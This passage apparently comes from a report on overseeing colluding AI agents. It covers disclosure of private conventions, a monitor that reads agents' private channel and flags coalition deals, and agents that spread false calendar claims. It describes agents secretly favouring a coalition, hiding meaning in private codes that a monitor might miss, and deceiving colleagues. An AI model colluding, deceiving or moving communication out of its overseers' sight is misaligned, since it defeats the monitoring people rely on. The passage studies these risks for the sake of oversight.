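The alternative is to let agents keep their conventions but require them to explain what they mean, as Law 40 does in bridge. A team could maintain a public list of its special meanings, and the auditor could test the list on new records, for example by recalculating the convention gap with the disclosed meanings in place of the literal ones. If a scout and digger disclosed their whole code, the auditor would predict every successful dig, and the gap would fall from 42 points to zero. Any remaining gap would suggest that the list was incomplete.

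An incomplete list of conventions wouldn't prove dishonesty, because a trained network may follow a convention that it can't describe. The bridge case also shows how hard it can be to prove that someone has explained only part of a code. The auditor would need to see the private information and estimate how often each action should succeed, which is much harder in an office than in a card game.

Nakamura and colleagues tested a form of compulsory disclosure on agents instructed to favour their coalition. A GPT-5.4 mini monitor read the private channel and posted a report on the public one whenever it found agents secretly dividing up tasks. With the monitor, the average coalition advantage fell from 3.80 to 0.42. The confidence interval for the reduction is wide (0.71 to 6.06) but excludes zero.

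The monitor had instructions to flag any private agreement between agents about who would do which task, even if it harmed no one, so it could report two agents that were only trying to avoid duplicate work. It also relied on understanding the messages, so it might have missed agents that used a private code.

Some lawmakers have proposed banning communication between pricing algorithms, or banning the algorithms altogether. *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2026) argues that rules should instead separate the information that algorithms need to make good decisions from the information that predictably helps them collude. The two are difficult to separate in a cooperative team, where a message such as "I'll take the tests" can help agents make good decisions or help them collude.

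Operators can sometimes prevent harm without restricting or decoding messages. In the meeting setting, Nakamura et al. had some agents spread false claims about when a colleague was available. When they gave every agent a reliable record of the colleague's calendar, cases in which an agent believed the claims fell from 8 in 40 to none, although the agents kept sending misleading messages at about the same rate.
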